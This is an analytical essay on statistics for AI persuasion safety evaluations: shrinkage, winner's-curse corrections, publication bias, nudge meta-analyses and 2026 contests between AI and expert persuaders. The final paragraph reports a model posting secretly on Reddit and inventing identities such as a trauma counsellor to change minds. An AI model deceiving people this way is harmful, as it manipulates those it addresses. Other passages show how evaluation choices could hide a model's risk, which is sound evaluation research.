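Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, trace a strong mathematical argument for shrinking to a result that Charles Stein published in the 1950s. When someone estimates three or more averages, suitable shrinkage has a smaller expected total squared error than taking each observed average at face value, whatever the true values are.

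However, Stein's result concerns the total error over all topics, and a safety evaluator may care about only one of them. Suppose again that the true effect is 4 points on nine topics and 14 on the tenth. The average is 5 and tau-squared is about 10, so the shrinkage fraction is 10/19. If the trial on the dangerous topic correctly measures its effect at 14, shrinkage will reduce the estimate to 9.7, below the threshold. The evaluator will then miss the dangerous topic, even though the other nine estimates improve.

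The 2 per cent figure for topic J also assumes that tau is known, but the ten topics are compatible with any tau from 0 to 5.6. At the upper limit, J's estimate keeps over three quarters of its distance from the average and shrinks only to 11.2. It passes 10 once tau reaches about 3.9, well within the interval. Under the hierarchical Bayesian model, which averages over the plausible values of tau, J has a 16 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. The 16 per cent is the better number to report, because most of the apparent certainty in the 2 per cent comes from ignoring how uncertain tau is with only ten topics.

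Shrunken estimates are also too bunched together to represent the extremes well. For the ten topics, they run from 4 to 7 and have a standard deviation of 0.87 points, half the estimated tau of 1.73. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, explain that such estimates are optimal for judging each unit separately, if the aim is to minimise squared error, but can misrepresent the overall distribution or the ranking. An evaluator who counted the shrunken estimates above 10 would therefore tend to underestimate how many topics have true effects that large.

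Shen and Louis proposed a set of estimates that balances the three goals. A simpler method also corrects the bunching. *triple_goal*, Lockwood's documentation for a statistical software function, calls it "constrained Bayes". The analyst moves the shrunken estimates away from the average until their spread is right. For the invented data, this means doubling each estimate's distance from the average, which puts J at 9. The shrunken estimate of 7 is still the better guess about J itself, but the set of estimates that includes the 9 gives a better picture of how the ten topics spread out.

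All these calculations assume that true effects follow a bell curve. Andrews and colleagues found that shrinkage-based intervals can miss the truth far more often than they should when this assumption fails. Their second application used estimates of how well children from different US neighbourhoods do as adults to select the best neighbourhoods in each of 50 large urban areas. In simulations, intervals based on a bell curve that should have contained the truth 95 per cent of the time did so between 1 per cent and just over 80 per cent of the time, depending on the area. On average, the intervals contained the truth less often in areas where the bell curve fitted worse.

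### Correcting for having picked the winner

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that makes no assumption about how true effects vary between topics. It uses the fact that the winning estimate had to beat the runner-up. In the invented data the runner-up is topic I, at 8 points, so J could win only with an estimate above 8. The analyst looks for the true effect at which half of all estimates above 8 would also be above J's estimate of 13, and finds 12.8 points. The 95 per cent interval, calculated similarly, runs from 5.1 to 18.9, compared with 7.1 to 18.9 before the correction.

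So this correction hardly changes J's estimate, while shrinkage almost halves it. Shrinkage uses the other nine topics as evidence of how large effects usually are, and an effect of 13 is unusual. The correction uses only the gap between first and second place, which is 5 points here, or 1.7 standard errors. If the runner-up had been at 12, J's corrected estimate would have dropped to 7.5, with an interval from about −20 to 18. When two topics are nearly tied, the winner probably came first by luck, and its estimate is weak evidence of its true effect.

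To avoid such enormous intervals, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method by default, which combines the correction with a wide interval that is valid for all topics at once. The hybrid interval can never be much wider than that one. In the neighbourhood data, the uncorrected estimate of the gain from moving to a selected area averaged 12.3 percentile points of adult income, with an average interval width of 1.1 points. The hybrid estimate averaged 10.3, with a width of 3.6, and the fully conditional estimate, which corrects only for the selection, averaged 8.2, with a width of 21.5.

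*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticises the hybrid method because it never quite returns to the ordinary interval, even when the winner is obvious. This is a small drawback in a safety evaluation. A more relevant problem is selecting several topics, such as every topic with an estimate above the threshold. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (2024) notes that the analyst must then account for selection and multiple testing together, and that existing methods either do not apply or are too cautious.

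The correction changed the San Jose result by no more than $3, because the site was so far ahead of the others. But the programme failed when the US Department of Labor later tried it at 12 new sites. Participants there earned $1,135 less than the control group over the same two-year period, a difference well within chance error. The estimate was negative even at the four sites that followed the original programme closely. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse cannot explain the failure, although they had to reconstruct the original standard errors from incomplete reports. The programme had also done well in a separate trial in San Jose. It probably did work there, perhaps because of its close links with local employers, which the other sites could not reproduce.

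This was disappointing for a developer hoping to commercialise the programme, but a safety evaluator would treat the same pattern as a warning. The worst-topic rule is meant to catch a model that is truly dangerous in one context and harmless in twelve others, because the harmless results would not make the danger less real.

Statistics alone cannot settle whether topic J is an exception of this kind or a chance result. If all ten true effects were 5, about 4 per cent of evaluations would still produce at least one estimate of 13 or more. That is rare enough to take seriously but far from proof, especially since the threshold is 10 and not 5.

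A new trial on topic J would be more informative than any correction. Because the evaluator has already chosen J, new participants would give an unbiased estimate. With about 1,190 people in each of two groups, the trial would have a 90 per cent chance of ruling out an effect of 10 points if J's true effect were 7. The total of 2,380 people is smaller than in the original evaluation. Using half the existing participants to choose the topic and the other half to estimate its effect also removes the bias, but the choice is worse because it rests on less data. In the JOBSTART simulations, the site selected from a split sample had a true effect about a quarter smaller than the site selected from the full sample.

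### Counting the topics above the threshold

A tail rule estimates the share of topics on which the true effect exceeds the threshold, and fails the model if that share is too large, so the verdict does not depend on any single topic. Mathur and VanderWeele (2018), in *New metrics for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects*, suggested that researchers routinely report this share with a confidence interval. One advantage they mention is that it can reveal some large effects even when the average looks like zero.

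If true effects follow a bell curve, the average and tau are enough to calculate the share of topics above the threshold. The threshold is 5 points above the invented average, which is 2.9 standard deviations when tau is 1.73. About 0.2 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that, or one topic in 500. This seems very safe, but the result depends heavily on tau.

| Tau (points) | Share of topics above 10 |
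|---|---|
| 0 (lower limit) | 0% |
| 1.7 (best estimate) | 0.2% |
| 3.0 | 5% |
| 5.6 (upper limit) | 18% |

The data are compatible both with a model that is never dangerous and with one that is dangerous on nearly a fifth of topics. If a framework allowed a model to be dangerous on up to 5 per cent of topics, the evaluator could not rule out that this model exceeded that limit.

Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, use a more cautious formula that also allows for error in the average and replaces the bell curve with the wider t-distribution. It gives about 2 per cent for the ten topics, ten times the simple figure, but still relies on a single estimate of tau. This is a problem even with more data, as their example of 22 trials of exercise programmes for people with heart failure shows. They estimated that the programme would noticeably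 harm quality of life in 2.6 per cent of comparable studies, but the figure ranged from 0.1 to 9.1 per cent when they used the two ends of tau-squared's confidence interval. They suggest having at least ten studies when the question is broad, and choosing the threshold before the analysis.

If the average is exactly 5, the upper limit for tau can be no higher than about 3.0 for the share of topics above 10 to be at most 5 per cent. Of the designs compared earlier for measuring tau, only the largest, with forty topics and 44,480 people, would provide enough data. Its upper limit would be 2.5, which gives a share of 2.3 per cent.

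The tail rule can also mislead because it assumes that effects follow a bell curve. In the earlier example, a model has an effect of 4 points on nine-tenths of topics and 14 on the rest. A bell curve puts the share of topics above 10 points at 4.8 per cent, when the true share is 10 per cent, so a 5 per cent limit would pass a model that should fail. Mathur and VanderWeele later developed a version that does not assume a bell curve. With only ten topics, though, any method that counts topics can only give shares in multiples of 10 per cent, so it can't distinguish a share of 2 per cent from one of 8.

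Despite these problems, a tail rule handles the number of topics better than the alternatives do. Testing more topics of the same kind inflates the raw maximum, but it makes the estimated share more precise without pushing it up. Adding harmless topics can still lower the share, so the choice of topics matters as much as it does for the average.

### Weighting topics by harm

An ordinary average counts a point of persuasion about museum objects the same as a point about a fraudulent investment. A harm-weighted average gives more weight to topics where changing someone's mind would do more damage, or where misuse is more likely. This can address the dilution problem, because harmless topics added to the list get little or no weight.

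Suppose topic J is the fraudulent investment and the other nine topics are policies. The evaluator treats the ten as a fixed list because the weights are specific to these topics.

| Weight on J, relative to each other topic | Weighted average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 6.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 4.8 to 9.7 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 5.6 to 12.0 |

The evaluator can rule out an average of 10 with a weight of five but not with a weight of ten. Nobody can measure the relative harm of fraud and policy persuasion accurately enough to choose between those weights. Anyone who set the weights after seeing the results could produce almost any verdict, and would bring back the winner's curse by giving more weight to the topic with the largest estimate. The interval also widens as the weight on J increases, because the result then depends more on 278 people.

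A simpler approach is to group the topics by what could go wrong before testing, and to judge each group by its own average. Suppose the evaluator had put topics D, H and J in a group about money. Their average is 7.3 points, with an interval from 3.9 to 10.7, so the evaluator can't rule out that the group's true average reaches the threshold. The other seven topics average 4.0, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.2, and pass easily.

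This is a reasonable compromise. Averaging three topics reduces the noise in the estimate, and seven policy questions can no longer mask a problem in finance. It also fits Google's reference to identified contexts better than a single average of all topics does. A developer could still dilute a group with easy topics, and a group average can still mask one bad topic among two mild ones. But it is easier to defend putting investment fraud in its own group than to defend the claim that it is exactly ten times as harmful as a misleading argument about pensions.

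### Four verdicts on the same ten topics

Here are the verdicts from the four main rules. For the tail rule, the framework tolerates a share of up to 5 per cent.

| Rule | Result | Verdict on the 10-point threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.0 points (2.5 to 7.5) | Not reached |
| Raw worst topic | 13 points | Reached |
| Shrunken worst topic | 7 points | Not reached |
| Tail | 0.2% of topics (0 to 18%) | Cannot rule out |

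Of the four rules, only the average rule gives a secure verdict, because its whole interval is below 10. But it describes the typical topic, so it cannot clear the model under a framework that aims to prevent serious harm in a single context.

The raw worst-topic rule is the least defensible. In 39 per cent of evaluations, it would fail a model whose effect is 5 on every topic, and it does not use the standard error. Requiring every topic to pass is better, because J's verdict is then "cannot rule out", which fairly describes an interval from 7.1 to 18.9.

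The verdict from the shrunken estimate looks reassuring, but it depends on tau. J is 7 points at the best estimate of tau and 11.2 at the upper limit, which would reverse the verdict. A developer who published only the 7 would be presenting the favourable end of a wide range. The tail rule relies on the same tau, but its result shows the uncertainty in tau. For a framework concerned with particular contexts, its verdict is therefore the most honest of the four, namely that the evaluator does not know whether a small but important share of topics is over the threshold.

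That verdict should lead to more research before anyone treats it as final. Retesting topic J would show whether the one alarming result was real, and testing more topics would narrow the interval for tau. Which to fund first depends on whether an attacker would actually use topic J.

### How much an attacker gains by choosing

An attacker has to run tests to find the topic on which a model works best, and faces the same noise as the evaluator. The attacker argument assumes that this search succeeds. Suppose tau is 1.7 and an attacker repeats the ten trials with 278 people each, then uses the topic with the highest estimate. That estimate will average 10.3 points, but the true effect on the chosen topic will average only 6.3, compared with 7.7 if the attacker had perfect information. If tau were 5.6, the true effect on the chosen topic would average 12.5, so the value of choosing depends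 mostly on how much the true effects differ between topics.

Political campaigns have faced a similar problem for years. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements for Democratic candidates or against Republican ones on about half a million people. The dataset included every relevant experiment, so the results do not depend on which ones a campaign chose to publish.

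The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidential level, and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the true effects were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points. (The article's text gives the 2018 figure as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) On average, the standard deviation was about half the mean effect, similar to the higher ratios for AI persuasion on different political topics.

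Hewitt and colleagues then simulated campaigns that produced several advertisements, tested them on survey participants and spent the rest of their money broadcasting the one that tested best. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per vote, each advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and each test participant costs $2.50.

| Total budget | Votes without testing | Extra votes from testing | Gain |
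|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

These gains already exclude the cost of the tests, which took up 10 to 13 per cent of the best budgets. They imply that the chosen advertisement was about 1.5 times as persuasive as the average one for the smaller campaign and 1.8 times for the larger. Choosing therefore helps an attacker a lot, and a well-funded attacker more than a poor one, but in both campaigns it less than doubled the persuasive effect.

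The attacker would probably have to do the testing, because general rules about persuasion were little help. Hewitt and colleagues examined features such as an advertisement's tone, its messenger and its use of facts, and found that the features that predicted success in one election often did not in the next. An attacker therefore can't simply look up the best approach, which is some comfort to a safety evaluator, but the evaluator can't confidently guess the most dangerous topic from a list either.

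The comparison between campaigns and attackers is imperfect. A campaign chooses among messages for a fixed purpose, and cannot switch to a different candidate whose advertisements would work better. A foreign government trying to influence a particular vote is similarly constrained. But a fraudster can choose the product, the story and the victims, so the range of possible effects may be wider. The simulations also assume that differences between advertisements shrink in proportion to their average effect outside the survey, where the researchers estimate that effects are about a hundred times smaller. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption.

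Even with these limits, the results suggest a way to adjust the average rule for an attacker who chooses. If testing lets a well-funded attacker achieve 1.8 times the average effect, a model with an average of about 5.6 points reaches 10 in that attacker's hands, so the evaluator should compare the average with 5.6 instead of 10. The invented model's average of 5 is below that threshold, but the upper end of its interval is 7.5, so the evaluator could no longer clear it. The smaller campaign's factor of 1.5 gives a threshold of 6.7, and the evaluator still could not clear the model.

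## What failed replications in persuasion research teach

The average, worst-topic and tail rules all assume that each trial gives an unbiased estimate. A margin of error accounts for chance, but not for missing trials or analyses that researchers changed after seeing the data. In psychology and political science, this kind of bias has made some ways of influencing people look several times stronger than they were, and pooling more studies did not remove it.

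### How published effects become too large

Journals prefer significant results, so researchers often leave other results unpublished. Suppose many teams test the same message, its true effect is 5 points, and journals accept only estimates significantly above zero. A small trial can then be published only if it overestimates the effect.

| People per group | Standard error | Trials that pass | Average published effect |
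|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 | about 1 in 8 | 14.8 |
| 139 | 3 | about 2 in 5 | 8.0 |
| 556 | 1.5 | about 9 in 10 | 5.3 |

With 35 people per group, an estimate has to reach 11.8 points to be significant, more than twice the true effect.

Pooling forty of the published trials, each with 139 people per group, gives an average of about 8 points and a 95 per cent interval from 7.1 to 8.9, which excludes the true effect. Averaging cancels errors that differ in direction from trial to trial, but these mostly point the same way, so adding more trials only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The trials would also look unusually consistent. Because the low estimates are missing, the variance of the rest is about 2.7, when chance alone should produce 9, and the analyst would estimate a tau of zero.

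The same thing can happen within one evaluation. If the evaluator of the ten invented topics had published only the three significant results, H, I and J, the average would have been 9 points instead of 5.

Researchers can also get a significant result by changing the analysis, a practice known as p-hacking. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the methods: ending a study as soon as the result is significant, removing outliers, and adding or dropping variables in the statistical model. It also notes that people may do this without realising it. A researcher who checks the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive, nearly three times the nominal 5 per cent.

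### Meta-analyses against large replications

Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, examined 15 effects in psychology that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication. In each replication, many laboratories fixed their method beforehand and reported whatever they found. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the effects, and on average the meta-analysis gave an effect almost three times as large as the replication did. The researchers also tried three statistical corrections for bias, which made little difference.

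Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) argue in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* that selective reporting cannot fully explain the gap between meta-analyses and replications. They reanalysed 13 of the meta-analyses under the worst-case assumption that journals almost never publish anything except significant results in the expected direction. They discarded all such results and pooled the rest. The average effect fell from 0.39 standard deviations to 0.17, but in 8 of the 13 cases the reanalysed estimate was still larger than the replication's.

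The analysis is less conservative than it sounds if researchers also massaged results that never reached significance, because it keeps those results. Still, Lewis and colleagues offer a plausible second explanation, which is that researchers who study an effect for years tailor their materials to their participants, while a multi-laboratory project gives everyone the same materials. One original experiment asked non-Muslim British students to imagine meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites in nine countries used Muslims as the unfamiliar group, although prejudice against Muslims probably differed between those countries.

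Small changes in method can affect the result of even a simple experiment. Lewis and a colleague repeated a study of how people learn categories and got an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 in the original. They tried four more times, each time removing minor differences from the original method, and ended with an effect of 0.71.

The published averages still showed roughly which effects were strong, but not how strong they were. Effects that were larger in the meta-analyses tended to be larger in the replications too, with a correlation of 0.72. Lewis and colleagues estimate that in a typical meta-analysis, about a fifth of the true effects were as small as the replication's average or smaller. A rough ordering of effects would be enough to rank AI models by persuasiveness, but a risk threshold depends on the size of the effect.

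### Looking for results that nobody published

A funnel plot is the simplest way to look for missing studies. It shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster at the top and small ones scatter widely below, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one bottom corner is empty.

Egger's test turns the picture into a number by fitting a line to see whether effects get larger as standard errors do. With few trials it seldom detects anything. Suppose that five trials have a standard error of 2 points and five have a standard error of 4, and that selective reporting makes the small trials come out 2 points too high compared with the large ones. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of

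√(4/5 + 16/5) = 2 points

The bias is only one standard error, so the test would detect it about 17 per cent of the time. The test can't be run on the ten invented topics, because every trial has the same standard error, which leaves no slope to estimate. Evaluators who sensibly give each topic the same number of people therefore can't use this check.

A funnel plot can also be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias. Small studies may have used more intensive persuasion or picked more receptive people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* reports a clearly significant Egger's test but warns that such tests and plots are often too weak to establish whether there is bias. It recommends correcting for possible bias whether or not the test finds any.

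Trim-and-fill is meant to correct a lopsided funnel. The analyst removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side, finds the centre of the rest, then restores the extreme studies and adds an invented mirror image of each. This is risky when the studies are topics in a safety evaluation, because it can hide a topic on which the model may be dangerous. If an analyst decided that topic J, at 13 points, had a missing counterpart, the invented trial would have an effect of −4.8, since the other nine topics average 4.1. The average of all eleven would then drop from 5 to 4.1, the same as if topic J had been left out.

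Selection models are more principled. They estimate how much more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones, and give the non-significant ones more weight to compensate. If significant results were five times as likely to be published, each published non-significant result counts as five. But the analyst has to estimate that ratio as well as the average effect and tau. Lewis and colleagues note that the usual selection model needs many studies to work well. An analyst can learn almost nothing about the ratio from ten trials with three significant results.

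### Nudges in journals and in government

Research on nudges shows how much a correction can change a result when there are hundreds of studies. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as making one option the default. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that most of the hundreds of nudging studies reported a positive effect, often a significant one.

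Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which they called moderate, and calculated that the true average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe. They mostly used the uncorrected figures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, objected that the bias was severe by the usual standard. The slope in Egger's test was 2.10, so the reported effect would tend to be 0.42 larger in a study with a standard error of 0.2 than in a very precise one, a difference almost as large as the published average.

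Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that fits many models, some that assume publication bias and some that don't, and gives more weight to those that predicted the data best.

| Analysis | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval | In points, if the SD is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 | 10.8 |
| Corrected, all results | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Corrected, most precise result from each study | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.24 | 2.8 |

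If these were results for an AI model and the threshold were 10 points, the correction alone would reverse the verdict.

"No evidence" in the title slightly overstates the findings. In the analysis of all results, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges had any average effect. In the analysis of the most precise results, the data were about three times as likely if there was an effect. The evidence against an effect was strong only for some kinds of nudge, such as those that just provide information. It was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice.

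Nearly every category also contained real variation, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) disputed both the size and the consistency of the effects reported by Mertens and colleagues. *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises research suggesting that a nudge's success depends on whether it favours something the person already wanted. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, called the original meta-analysis "typical and representatively problematic" and criticised the practice of meta-analysis itself.

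That goes too far as advice for safety evaluators, who can choose similar trials in advance instead of collecting whatever the journals contain. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied a collection of this kind in *RCTs to Scale*, using the records of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, by two organisations that test nudges for governments. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and 1.4 in the government trials.

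The effect in the academic trials was about six times the effect in the government trials in percentage points, but about four times in relative terms (increases of 33.4 and 8.0 per cent), because fewer people in the government trials would have acted without a nudge. DellaVigna and Linos attribute the gap mainly to selective publication and small academic samples. The smaller effect was still highly significant, and useful because rewording a letter is cheap. A government that relied on the journals would have correctly expected nudges to work but greatly overestimated their effect.

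### Campaigns, canvassers and message design

In political persuasion, the corresponding test is to contact real voters instead of surveying people. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. They found effects in two unusual situations. In the first, a candidate took an unusually unpopular position and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted people long before the election and measured the result immediately, but those effects faded.

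Surveys give larger effects even without selective publication. Hewitt and colleagues had the complete archive of campaigns' advertising tests and still found average effects of 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points among survey participants. Much of the difference must come from the setting, since a survey participant has agreed to watch the advertisement and answers a question straight afterwards.

In a more notorious case, LaCour and Green reported in *When Contact Changes Minds* (2014) that a single conversation with a gay canvasser lastingly increased support for same-sex marriage. In 2015, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, who had hoped to build on the work, found irregularities in the data. *Science* retracted the paper that year because LaCour had misstated how the survey was funded and how participants were rewarded, and could not produce the original data.

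The retraction left open whether canvassing works. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) ran a real experiment in which 56 canvassers spoke to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. A funnel plot would not have exposed the original study, which looked large and precise on its own. Researchers discovered the problem when they tried to use the method and examined the data, so outside access to participant-level results is a better safeguard than any test applied to published averages.

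*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness and Can't Be Counted On* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) describes a different kind of failure. It reviews 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might make, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The advantage of one design over another was usually small on average, and it varied too much between applications for anyone to rely on it for the next message. An average that is correct for past studies can still be a poor guide to a new case, and prediction intervals measure this problem.

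An evaluator who finds that an AI's emotional appeals fail on three topics therefore has little reason to expect them to fail on a fourth. An attacker who finds a tactic that works on three topics likewise can't expect much from it on a fourth, unless they can test it again.

### When a low result is the welcome one

The researchers in these cases mostly stood to gain from finding large effects. A developer with a model ready for release would rather find a small effect, so bias in its evaluations is likely to make the effect look smaller than it is.

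Chuard and colleagues looked for this kind of bias where scientists hope for a non-significant result. Biologists who randomly assign animals to groups often check that the groups did not already differ in traits such as body size, since a difference could undermine the experiment. By chance, 5 per cent of these checks should find a significant difference. About 12 of the 250 behavioural ecology articles that reported such checks should therefore have contained one, but only four did. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the articles reported 510 checks in total.

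The biologists probably either left out the unwelcome results or adjusted the data until the difference was no longer significant, a practice Chuard and colleagues call reverse p-hacking. Someone who stops adjusting as soon as the difference loses significance should end up with a p-value just over 0.05. The researchers found no cluster there, and fewer p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15. They consider omission the simpler explanation but cannot rule out reverse p-hacking.

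This evidence comes from ecology, and nobody has done a comparable study of AI companies. But if scientists leave out awkward results to avoid a reviewer's complaint, companies probably sometimes do the same when a product launch is at stake.

A developer does not even have to hide anything to get a low result. Suppose that a model with its best prompt moves people by 12 points compared with no persuasion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompts that did not ask for facts and evidence were about 78 per cent as effective as prompts that did, which would reduce the 12 points to 9.4. A conversation was also 41 per cent more persuasive than a written message by the same model. If the control group reads such a message, the measured effect shrinks to

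9.4 × (1 − 1/1.41) ≈ 2.7 points

This assumes that the two reductions multiply. An evaluator could defend either choice, and every number in the report would be true, but together the choices would move the model from above the threshold to far below it. If Lewis and colleagues are right that tailored materials work better, using one standard prompt for every topic also understates the risk, because an attacker will tailor the materials.

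Requiring the developer to rule out an effect of 10 points removes the advantage of running small trials, but it may tempt the developer to repeat trials without disclosing it. A topic whose true effect is exactly 10 points has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single trial. If the developer runs the trial three times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 14 per cent.

Pooling does not help with any of this. If each of the ten invented trials underestimated its effect by 1.5 points, nobody could detect the error from a single trial, which has a standard error of 3. The pooled average would also be 1.5 points too low, but its common-effect standard error is only 0.95. *99% Impossible* (Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2019) examines the same problem in academic papers, where researchers combine several of their own studies to strengthen a conclusion. It shows that this is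 valid only if the researchers did not selectively report studies or analyses. A developer that pools its own trials relies on the same assumption, and preregistration is the main way to make it credible.

An outsider can at least work out how much selection it would take to change a verdict, by turning the method of Lewis and colleagues around. Suppose the developer was five times as likely to publish a topic without a significant effect as a topic with one. Each of H, I and J then stands for five topics:

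(5 × 27 + 23) / (5 × 3 + 7) ≈ 7.2 points

Here 27 is the sum of the three significant estimates and 23 is the sum of the other seven. In the worst case, only H, I and J count, and their average is 9 points. The common-effect interval runs from 5.6 to 12.4, so the evaluator could no longer rule out an average of 10. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because the three estimates are probably too high even if nothing is missing. But anyone can do it if the developer publishes the result for each topic.

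Researchers benefit from striking results and companies from unremarkable ones, so academic studies of AI persuasion may err in the opposite direction from developers' own reports. A difference between them does not prove that either is wrong about the model.

### The 2026 contests and their limits

The contests between AI and expert humans avoid most of the faults that spoiled earlier research. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four experiments, which comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI had an advantage over every kind of opponent they tested. That advantage was also significant on all ten policy issues, so the average does not depend on a single topic.

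The human debaters included four world champions. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching improved their persuasive effect by only 1.0 point, which was not significant.

In the last experiment, the AI and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is less certain than the 14.7 pence gap because the canvassers' own effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Most of the gap came from larger gifts rather than more donors.

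The stakes were also tiny. Participants were giving away a fraction of a pound, whereas the canvassers' firm had previously raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, says the researchers overstate this result, because such small donations may not generalise to ordinary ones. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but not to doubt that the AI changed behaviour as well as opinions.

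The follow-up after five to ten months, which was not preregistered, gives some reassurance that people had not just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4, while a small part of the AI's effect remained. For donations, neither had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

Why the AI succeeded matters most for what happens outside the laboratory. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered little, and participants could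 hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

An advantage that comes from the volume of text depends on people continuing to read. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations of this length would be hard to reproduce with unpaid people.

### Why the effect may not show up in the world

Tadepalli calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion" and argues that there is very little sign of real persuasion outside it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. None of the first five foreign influence operations that OpenAI documented scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

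This evidence is weaker than it looks. Advertisements made with AI differ from conversations with AI, and an election has no control group, so the Republicans might have done even worse without the spending. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and successful ones may be harder to find, which would be another case of selective reporting.

Tadepalli's most informative figure concerns reach. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7 per cent of them replied. Suppose that everyone who replied moved by 13 points, about as much as the participants in the contests. The average effect on all the voters contacted would be

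0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.2 points

An experiment would need about 200,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so polls are unlikely to show it. A model can therefore be as persuasive as the laboratory results suggest without having a visible effect on an election.

A small average effect can still mean many changed answers. At a response rate of 1.7 per cent, a campaign that texted ten million voters would get replies from 170,000. In Kalla's field experiment, one openly persuasive conversation changed the answers of a net 21 per cent of participants on a yes-or-no policy question. At that rate, the campaign would change about 36,000 answers, at least for a while. People who reply to a text are not a random sample, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how even a low response rate could matter in a close race.

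Kalla's own experiment is better evidence about the gap than any election result because it had a control group. Eight weeks of arguments slipped into ordinary chatbot use changed the same yes-or-no answer by 1 percentage point. However, the study covered only one economic policy, and the stealth chatbot could argue only when the subject came up. The experiment therefore cannot show how the gap varies between topics, or how much of it came from the disguise rather than from having too few chances to argue.

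Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also sees attention as the main obstacle in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. By that estimate, a campaign using AI could persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters for the same money. This is a real advantage, but a much less dramatic one than beating world champions.

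Linch goes further and lowers his estimate of the capability itself. Because AI seems to have so little influence in practice, he places current models between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, and he gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments. He also presents evidence that experiments can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's own test placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. When researchers from Zurich secretly let the model post there, it reached the 98th percentile, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles are not strictly comparable, because the first test used paid raters and the second real users, but a criminal could tell such lies without an ethics board forbidding them.

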